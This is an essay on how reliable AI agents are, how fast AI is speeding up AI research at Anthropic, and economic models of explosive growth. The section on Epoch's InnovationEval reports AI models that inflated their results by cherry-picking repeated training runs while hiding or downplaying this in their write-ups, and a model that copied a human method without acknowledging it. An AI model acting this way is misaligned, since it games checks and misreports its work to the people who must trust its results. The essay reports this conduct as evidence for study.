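A system that works alone for a long time without a checker has to be extremely reliable at every step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests reliability with 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the same models may be more dependable on work that involves only text.

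A success rate of 97% sounds high, but suppose a job has many steps, each one has to be right, and nobody corrects mistakes along the way. The chance that the whole job succeeds is then:

chance of success = *p*^*n*

Here *p* is the chance of getting one step right and *n* is the number of steps.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 5% | almost 0% |
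| 99% | 90% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a system gets each step right 97% of the time, a 23-step job is more likely to fail than succeed. To complete a 100-step job nine times out of ten, it can make a mistake on only about one step in a thousand.

The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, which METR's results contradict. If the best public models had the same chance of failing in every hour of a task, a 50% success rate at 12 hours would imply an 80% success rate at about 3.9 hours. METR's figure is only 1.5 hours. The models fail more often than the formula predicts on fairly short tasks, but by the same reasoning they would do better than it predicts on very long ones. GPT-5's results suggest why, since it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length. A model may therefore complete a long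 job if it can do every part dependably, but it will fail a short job that includes a task it can't do, however many times it tries. Agents can also notice and correct some of their own mistakes.

Even an imperfect checker makes a large difference. If it catches nine out of ten mistakes and the system fixes them, an error rate of 3% per step falls to 0.3%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 5% to 74%. If it catches 99 out of 100, the chance rises to 97%. A copy of the same model would be a poor checker because it may make the same mistakes.

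An early mistake can also spread to everything built on it, as when the wrong sign invalidated three of OpenAI's manuscripts. In the billing office, a system that recorded the wrong number of items per carton would repeat the mistake on every later invoice for that product, and it might treat the resulting complaints as a new problem to solve.

The Riemann proof could reach 17 million lines because a machine checked every step. Lean's kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, so Claude could keep building without a person reading each line. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncaught error, the whole proof would have only about a 1 in 24 million chance of being correct.

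## AI research done by AI

AI research produces the next AI system. If a model finds a way to train models with less computing power, its developer can use the computing power saved to train a better model, which can then help look for the next improvement. Repairing a billing routine, by contrast, does not make an AI system better at repairing routines.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the feedback in AI research into two loops. In the first, better algorithms can make further algorithms easier to find, for example because experiments run faster. In the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems can do more of the research. Whether the feedback accelerates or dies out depends partly on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which is the central question in models of explosive growth.

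### What AI supplies

AI research needs ideas, code, experiments and computing power, and AI supplies very different shares of each.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report credited Claude with a "large majority" of the code that the company added to its products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Epoch AI looked for the same shift toward AI-written code in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each accepted change without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of the days that contributors worked, each produced code that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. The exact amounts are uncertain because AI models made the estimates.

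Agents also set up and run many of the experiments. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout model development. Sol was given a fairly vague prompt and carried out Luna's post-training, the later stage of training that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. At Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

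The source of the ideas is harder to determine. The Decoder also reports Anthropic's estimate that people make only a single-digit percentage of the "directional decisions" in its research, while Claude handles the incremental work between major changes of approach. The human share is much higher in Claude Code sessions, where people make about 70% of the planning decisions, but those sessions cover other kinds of work. A count of decisions also gives choosing a project the same weight as choosing the next setting to test, so people could make 5% of the decisions and still determine what the rest are about.

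AI can write code that gets more out of the same chips, but companies still have to buy the computing power. They also have to divide it between training new models, running experiments and running the agents that do the research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, is the most detailed outside evidence so far. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient the company's training methods had become, and figures on staff, computing power and spending on agents. The full list of METR's evidence, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too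 sensitive.

METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is an index that combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, explains that Anthropic then fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a break and one after it, and compares their slopes. METR reports that the slope since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. For example, the ratio would be 1.9 if the index had risen by 10 points a year before the break and 19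 points a year after it.

The acceleration is much harder to see in the models Anthropic has released. Mowshowitz notes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that the pace was unchanged apart from a single jump at Mythos. The unreleased models rule that out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Nobody outside the company can test them, so the public has to take their scores on trust.

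METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers this estimate very uncertain. By that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps people do research and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

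The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index favors tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. But some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

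Outsiders can't weigh these possibilities properly because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative from a report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

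There are some reasons to trust that judgment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free access to their models. METR has also criticized Anthropic before, saying in May 2026 that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report used a small and poorly framed staff survey. Mowshowitz says the new result also surprised METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration.

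Anthropic's estimates rose over the same months. In August it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. A document it published with a later model, Haiku 5.5, put the speedup at 1.7 times, or 1.9 times with the newest unreleased models. METR says the August report understated the speedup already under way.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which is met if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended filing for its stock market listing, dated November 10, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from its current models. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on the policy and METR's report, that the company had already crossed the threshold. Both sides accept that progress has sped up, but they seem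 to differ on whether current models have done enough of the work to count. The evidence that might settle this is largely redacted.

### Why faster researchers don't mean equally fast research

In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, a much higher figure than METR's. METR treated this as very weak evidence because the staff had put little effort into their answers and because making individuals faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

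METR had already found that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints these results.

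The developers in the earlier study mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. In February 2026, METR reported new results with late-2025 tools that no longer showed a slowdown. Developers from the earlier study finished 18% faster with AI (range 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits finished 4% faster (range 15% faster to 9% slower).

Both ranges include no effect, but the true gain was probably larger than measured. Developers who depend on AI have good reason to avoid a study that forbids it on some tasks, or to leave out the tasks where AI helps most. METR considered this problem so severe that it began redesigning the experiment. The trials therefore don't reliably show how much AI speeds up developers today, but they are still good evidence that people can misjudge their own speed by a wide margin.

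Later surveys may have the same flaw. Technical workers told METR in 2026 that AI had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind.

Counting output avoids the problem of self-assessment. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. In July, METR used this figure to estimate the increase in research. In one standard economic model, if coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, eight times the code means √8, or about 2.8, times the research. Every model METR tried gave more than 2. But these estimates hold only if a line of code is worth as much as before, and AI may write longer programs to do the same job.

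The economist Benjamin Jones, who is not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti, offers a simple way to connect gains on individual tasks to the speed of research as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), the outcome depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the other tasks hold research back. When every task is necessary and none can replace another, the formula is:

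speed-up = 1 ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*g*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI can't do, measured by the time it used to take, and *g* is how many times faster AI does the rest. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9 days, but the other 10 days remain, so the project takes 10.9 days. With *p* = 0.1 and *g* = 100, the speed-up is about 9.2.

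| Share AI can't do (*p*) | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is very fast at its share of the work, making it even faster adds little to the overall speed-up. If AI doesn't speed up 10% of the work (*p*), raising its speed-up on the rest (*g*) from 100 to 200 increases the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.6. Halving *p* while *g* stays at 100 increases it to 16.8.

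The formula can reconcile the staff's estimate with METR's. If AI made 55% of Anthropic's research process 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, research would go about twice as fast overall. The 45% could include waiting for experiments to finish, which an employee might not count as part of the job. These figures are only an illustration, and the staff may also have overestimated their gains.

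The code figures are also open to doubt. If coding took half of researchers' time and each project needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double both research and the amount of code used. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that something else changed. Researchers may be using code in place of other work, for example by trying ten variations instead of thinking hard about one. AI may also have sped up the rest of the job, or a line of code may now accomplish less.

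*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better AI technology as both getting more research out of each chip and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. The capability elasticity sets how quickly this share falls. If the share starts at 10% and the elasticity is 1, doubling the technology level cuts the share to 5%. If the elasticity is 0.1, the same doubling cuts it only to about 9.3%, and people remain nearly as much of a bottleneck as before. The elasticity in practice depends on which tasks are left.

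### Whether agents can invent a method

Inventing new methods may be one research task still left to people. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do it, in an experiment called InnovationEval. It asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one, giving each model 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique that people had invented and neither model had seen. In this technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

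Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it also slowed training. With the same training time, it achieved 15%, and Sol seems to have done this by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Training involves chance, so this can make a useless method appear to work. If scores typically vary by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average even when nothing has improved. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeated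 runs out of its write-up.

This makes the agents less useful even when they find something, because a person has to check every result. Otherwise, the next round of research could build on an improvement that didn't exist.

Newer models did better but still did not solve the task. Their training data probably included the paper on the human method, so the test no longer measured invention. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several failed experiments. These models already had the idea but could not match the original result, which suggests that carrying out an idea is also a bottleneck.

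Epoch's test sets a high standard because it requires agents to rediscover a method that people published after it had worked. Many human researchers also spend thousands of dollars on ideas that fail. The test covers only one method, so it can't show how often agents would succeed elsewhere.

Agents also fell short in open-ended research, where they had to decide what a good answer would look like as well as find one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the six-day test in which the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers rejected the agents' attempts at the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues chose these graders because earlier studies relied on narrow tests with automatic scoring, which leave out open-ended research, or on anonymous reviewers at busy conferences, who can be careless or inconsistent.

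The agents did all the engineering without help. They read the literature, set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and formatted the papers, according to R&D World. They had little trouble with work that somebody could specify in advance, but did not make substantial progress on the research questions. One of the original authors called the agents' experiments and choices of method "bizarre".

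### Where agents beat researchers

Agents did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026). The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks already measured these failures. The agents proposed and tested training methods and data, aiming to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable.

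The best methods reduced all ten failures significantly. They also worked in longer test conversations, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and on a benchmark the agents had not used. A method that merely exploited the original tests would probably have failed on new ones.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the researchers' methods. Agents that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than agents that started from their own, so human guidance seems to have added little here.

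However, the comparison favored the agents, because they could see their scores and try again, while the researchers had only one attempt at producing a method. Some of the agents' advantage may come from having more attempts rather than better ideas. This hardly matters to a company that wants fewer deceptive models, since it can also give agents many attempts. But the result doesn't show that agents would beat researchers who could also run experiments and revise their methods.

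### How these results fit together

The studies differ in the feedback the agents received and in what they had to beat.

| Study | Feedback during the work | Standard for success |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Scores on public safety benchmarks | Ideas from researchers with up to eight hours |
| Owen | Scores after training | A published method that had worked |
| Kirgis and colleagues | AI reviews of uneven quality | Acceptance by the researchers who wrote the original papers |

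Clear scores helped the agents in the safety study, but Epoch's agents also had scores, so scores can't fully explain the difference in results. Epoch's task probably also required more invention. An agent can often reduce a known failure by finding the right mixture of familiar training methods and data, but to match a new technique, it has to find something those methods don't provide. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had neither a clear score nor a known kind of solution, and made the least progress.

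All of this is consistent with a doubling of the pace at Anthropic. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, in a company where people still choose the research directions and judge the most important results. Progress there can come from many small gains, such as faster training code, cleaner data and quicker experiments. If agents help find twice as many such gains a month, models can improve faster even if no agent invents a major new technique. Anthropic's internal models are also newer than those in the three studies, so some of the weaknesses may already be smaller.

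Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's internal figures and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. That is a short record to extend by more than a year, and the first 26% was presumably the easiest to hand over. To lead the research, Claude would have to do well at the open-ended choices that agents handled worst in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, and at the judgments on which most models in *TASTE* did no better than guessing.

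Research on making AI safe may be especially hard to automate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of it involves vague tasks whose results people can't easily check. Even without trying to deceive anyone, automated researchers could then produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The ten failures in the safety study were a favorable case for automation because benchmarks for them already existed. If agents speed up capability research that has clear scores more than safety research that lacks them, the gap between the two will grow.

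### Computing power as a bottleneck

Even agents with excellent judgment would need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a company has enough chips for ten full-size experiments a week. A thousand AI researchers might propose 10,000 in that time, but the company could still run only ten. Running the agents also takes chips, which could leave fewer for experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor. In a common formula that gives the two equal weight:

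research output = (½ × *C*^*r* + ½ × *L*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

*C* is computing power and *L* is research labor, both relative to their starting levels, and the elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − *r*). If AI increased research labor a hundredfold while computing power stayed the same, an elasticity of 2 would give about 30 times as much research. An elasticity of one half would give just under twice as much, and adding more labor could never raise research above twice its starting level.

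Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the simpler version, the two inputs are substitutes, so more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In the version that accounts for the growing size of the best models, they are complements, so a shortage of chips holds research back however many researchers there are.

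Suppose a company's computing power grows tenfold over several years, but so does the computing power needed to train one leading model. The company has ten times as much computing power for research, but no gain if research capacity is measured by the number of full-size experiments it can run.

Which version is right therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a technique that works on a model one-hundredth the size usually works on the full-size model, a company can run a thousand small tests a week instead of ten large ones. If many techniques work only at one scale, it has to run the large tests. Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle this because they cover four companies at a time when people did nearly all the research, and an AI system might design experiments quite differently.

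One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better researchers need fewer experiments. If agents could predict which ideas were likely to work, the same ten experiments a week would yield more. So far, the evidence suggests that agents are often limited more by poor judgment than by a lack of computing power. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left more than half of their budgets unspent, and Epoch's agents used part of their processor time to repeat runs from which they learned nothing.

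AI can also make better use of existing chips. If agents found a way to train models with half the computing power, a company could run twice as many experiments of the same size. It might instead use the freed computing power to train larger models, as companies have tended to do, in which case each full-size experiment would need as much computing power as before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes gains in efficiency but deliberately leaves out limits on experiments and training, so it can't show whether the gains would overcome those limits.

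Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. They cite work suggesting that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could keep progress accelerating despite some bottlenecks. But factories would still have to make the newly designed chips, so improving hardware is slower than improving software that runs on chips a company already has.

METR found no evidence that a shortage of computing power at Anthropic would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the details. The doubling of the pace also doesn't settle whether computing power is a bottleneck. Training compute was not growing faster than before, which shows that other inputs could still speed up progress. But in the example with an elasticity of one half,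 progress could also almost double before the shortage of chips stopped it. If progress reached five or ten times the old pace while computing power kept growing as before, it would be much harder to argue that computing power and other inputs are strong complements.

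## When automation makes economic growth accelerate

AI research is a small part of the economy, so speeding it up affects growth mainly through the work better AI does in hospitals, shops, factories and offices. How much output rises depends on how many tasks machines take over there and how tightly the tasks left to people limit total output. The simplest case has a fixed list of tasks, no new ideas, and machines that can do some of the tasks in unlimited quantities.

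### Unlimited output from some tasks

Jones and Tonetti derive a short formula for this case:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*e* ÷ (1 − *e*))

Here *s* is the share of total spending that used to go to the tasks machines have taken over, and *e* is the elasticity of substitution, which has to be below one. The formula follows from the way the tasks combine. If machines multiply the output of their tasks by *x* and nothing else changes, then

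(new output ÷ old output)^(−*k*) = *s* × *x*^(−*k*) + (1 − *s*), where *k* = (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

As *x* grows, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero and only 1 − *s* remains. Solving for the ratio of outputs gives the formula.

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity of one half, the exponent is 1, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1 ÷ 0.98, a gain of about 2%. For a larger example, Jones and Tonetti note that about two thirds of GDP goes to labor, and suppose that machines take over half of this work, roughly everything a person could do remotely at a computer. Then *s* is one third. With an elasticity of 0.3, output is multiplied by 1.5^0.43, a gain of about 19% (the paper reports 18%, but the calculation gives 19%).

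| Elasticity | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

The elasticity matters a great deal when machines take over a large share of the work. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's journal article by the journal's managing editor, also gives a gain of 19%, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs. The two figures are consistent if Jones's article uses an elasticity of 0.2, the value Bayesian Investor reports from a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper.

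These are one-time gains. If cognitive work became unlimited over 20 years, the 19% gain would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth over that period and nothing afterwards.

The formula also keeps the amount of every other task fixed, so it leaves the displaced workers idle, as on the phone assembly line before the company moved everyone to inspection. If all the displaced cognitive workers moved to the work people still do, and were as good at it as those already there, the gain would be about 48% instead of 19%, with the same elasticity and no extra capital. Retraining a tax lawyer as an electrician takes years, so the gain in the first decade would probably be between these figures.

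Computers are the best historical example of a few tasks becoming almost free. Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, says an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Workers have not become 100 million times more productive, and US growth stayed near 2% a year. If computing could easily have replaced other kinds of work, output should have risen far more.

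### When ideas produce more ideas

A fixed list of tasks leaves out research, where automation could have a lasting effect on growth. Suppose that *Q* is the stock of ideas, *R* is the amount of research, and the stock grows each year by an amount proportional to

*R*^*a* × *Q*^*b*

The exponent *a* measures how much extra research helps. If *a* is 1, doubling research doubles the number of new ideas. The exponent is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

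The exponent *b* measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old discoveries make the next ones easier, as the invention of the microscope did in biology, and negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Jones and Tonetti use *a* = 1 and *b* = −2, based on earlier research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With these values, once the stock of ideas has doubled, the same amount of research adds only a quarter as much. Because the stock is also twice as large, its percentage growth rate falls to an eighth of what it was. Keeping the growth rate constant therefore takes eight times as much research for every doubling.

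Better ideas also raise output, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Suppose that research rises with the stock of ideas as *R* = *Q*^*c*. Substituting this into the expression above gives

(*Q*^*c*)^*a* × *Q*^*b* = *Q*^(*b* + *ac*)

Dividing by *Q* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *Q*^(*b* + *ac* − 1). If *b* + *ac* is less than one, growth slows as ideas accumulate. If it equals one, growth is steady. If it is more than one, each improvement speeds up the next, and the stock becomes infinite in finite time. The table shows how long successive doublings take when growth starts at 2% a year.

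| *b* + *ac* | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years |
| 1 | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years |
| 2 | 25 years | 12.5 years | 6.25 years |

In the last row, successive doublings take 25, 12.5, 6.25, … years, which add up to 50, so infinitely many doublings fit into half a century. No real economy can do this, so the infinite result means that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model, such as land or energy, stopped it.

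With *a* = 1 and *b* = −2, growth explodes only if *c* is greater than 3, which means each doubling of ideas must multiply research by more than eight.

Automation raises *c* because machines improve faster than people. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research receives a constant share of output. When the stock of ideas grows by 1%, people become 0.5% better at their tasks and machines 4.13% better at theirs. Jones and Tonetti multiply the machines' improvement by the ratio of capital's share of income to labor's share, about 0.57. This weight also accounts for the extra machines a richer economy builds. So *c* is 0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13, or about 2.85, if automation continues as in the past. If every machine improved as fast as those in the computer industry, the 4.13 would become 9.96 and *c* would be about 6.2.

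The first value is only just below the threshold of 3. Growth then doesn't fade away, because a growing population supplies more workers and more research. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth: ideas drive it, but research effort has to keep rising because ideas get harder to find. With population growing at 1% a year, the formula for long-run growth is

growth = *F* × 1% ÷ (1 − *F*), where *F* = *ac* ÷ (1 − *b*)

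*F* is 0.95 for the past pattern, which gives growth of 19% a year. So even the calibration without an explosion eventually reaches nearly ten times today's growth rate, though this takes a very long time. An *F* of 0.9 would give 9%, and 0.5 would give 1%.

Small changes in the evidence can move this calibration across the threshold. It was above the threshold in Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft and is below it in the March version. By their approximate formula for *F*, automating about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks a year would be enough for an explosion, and the rate for private business is 1.7%. That 1.7% rests on ChatGPT's estimates, so which side of the threshold the calibration falls on deserves little weight. The speed of the acceleration is a more useful result, because the simulated paths on the two sides look much the same for decades.

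### Jones and Tonetti's two simulations

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, output funds research, which improves machines much faster than it improves people. Firms then automate more tasks in both production and research. The elasticity is 0.3 throughout.

| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy behaves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
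| Automation rate at the start | 1.7% a year | 4% a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | about 6% by 2030, near 10% by 2040 |
| Income | in 2060, 13% above a steady 2% path | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the first simulation, automating more every year changes the economy only slightly. A person whose income in 2060 would be $80,000 on the steady path would have about $90,000 instead. Jones and Tonetti write that the growth rate is 2.5% in 2075, although their graph seems to reach that rate closer to 2060.

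The second simulation is better read as a what-if than as a forecast with dates. It begins around 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so the economy was not on this path then. If machines in general started to improve the way computers do in 2030, the later dates would presumably be pushed back by about a decade. The figures have also changed since March. Jones's May slides show growth starting at 4.7% in this case, and according to Bayesian Investor it reaches 13% by 2040.

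Even here, with *c* at twice the threshold, income takes about 40 years to become infinite. Machines quickly become very good at the tasks they already do, but improving at them further adds little, so faster growth depends on machines taking over the remaining tasks. Jones concludes that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

Long-run growth depends on what happens to the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of the tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If AI continues past patterns, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years and then diverge completely. If people always keep 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. That is slower than today's growth, although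 the economy would be far richer by then.

If machines do everything, growth rises without limit, and the arithmetic is simple. An economy that invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year grows by

20% × output per unit of capital − 5%

Jones and Tonetti start with capital worth two and a half years of output, so each dollar of capital produces 40 cents a year. If 20% of output is invested and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth is 20% × 0.4 − 5% = 3%. In today's economy, adding machines without adding people makes each machine less useful because nobody is free to run it, but this limit disappears when machines need no people. Doubling their productivity would then raise growth to 11%, and doubling it again would raise it to 27%. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds across several kinds of growth model that fully automating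 production would have dramatic effects even if people still did all the research, because machines could build more machines.

Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people may keep doing for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Professional sport could then stay human without limiting growth, because producing other goods, such as solar panels, doesn't depend on it. This is a fair objection to treating every human task as essential. But it relies on a forecast that robots will match a typical worker within a few years, and it extends to physical work a trend that METR measured on software tasks.

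### Davidson and colleagues' feedback loops

Jones and Tonetti's model has one stock of ideas for everything. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead separates several kinds of research, including research on AI software and on computer chips. In its model, AI systems act as additional workers in each kind of research and in ordinary production, which creates two feedback loops.

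In the technological loop, progress in one research sector speeds up progress in others. Better software makes AI workers more capable, and they can help design better chips. Better chips run more AI workers, who improve the software further and also work on medicines, materials and everything else. In the economic loop, AI workers raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

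Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, where each new idea is harder to find than the last. This extends the condition *b* + *ac* > 1 from one sector to several connected ones. A sector whose own ideas are getting harder to find can still grow explosively if other sectors keep supplying it with more AI workers.

Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to recent trends in AI. In it, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and the economy reaches a singularity (the point at which output becomes infinite) within six years.

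*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson and colleagues about the paper, reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, multiplying by about 3.3 a year. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, which is equivalent to another threefold increase in computing power each year. A company that kept its share of the world's chips could therefore train models each year as if it had ten times the previous year's computing power.

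Automating "all software research" is a very large assumption, even if the 5% sounds modest. It includes choosing research directions and inventing methods, where agents have so far done worst. According to the column, the simulation also leaves out bottlenecks from tasks only people can do. The six-year figure therefore assumes that software research no longer needs people and that the remaining human work doesn't limit growth.

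### Where the 13% threshold comes from

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues also use their model to calculate that AI would have to automate only 13% of tasks in every sector for growth to become explosive. The calculation needs labor's share of income, the automated share in each sector, and estimates of how fast returns to research diminish. Those estimates come from Bloom and colleagues' work on research productivity and a 2024 study of progress in language model algorithms.

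A simplified version shows how the threshold can be so low. The round numbers here are illustrative and are not Davidson and colleagues' estimates. Suppose that a 1% increase in work eventually has these effects on the AI workforce, counted by how much its members can do:

| Where the extra 1% of work goes | Eventual increase in the AI workforce |
|---|---|
| Chip research | 5% |
| AI software research | 1.5% |
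| Other research | 1% |
| Production of goods and services | 0.5% |
| All four | 8% |

If AI does 10% of the tasks in each sector, a 1% larger AI workforce adds 0.1% to the work done in every sector. That makes the AI workforce another 0.8% larger, which makes it another 0.64% larger, and so on. The increases shrink, and together with the original 1% they add up to 5%. If AI does 12.5% of the tasks, each 1% increase leads to another 1%, so the increases never shrink. The threshold is therefore 12.5%, which is one divided by the total of 8.

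Automating chip research contributes most to explosive growth because returns to chip research have diminished much more slowly than returns to other research. Davidson and colleagues find that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. They also find that automating 8% of tasks would double long-run growth, and automating 13% would remove the limit on growth altogether.

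Past the 13% threshold, growth no longer settles to a steady rate, but an economy just above it could still take many decades to reach very high growth.

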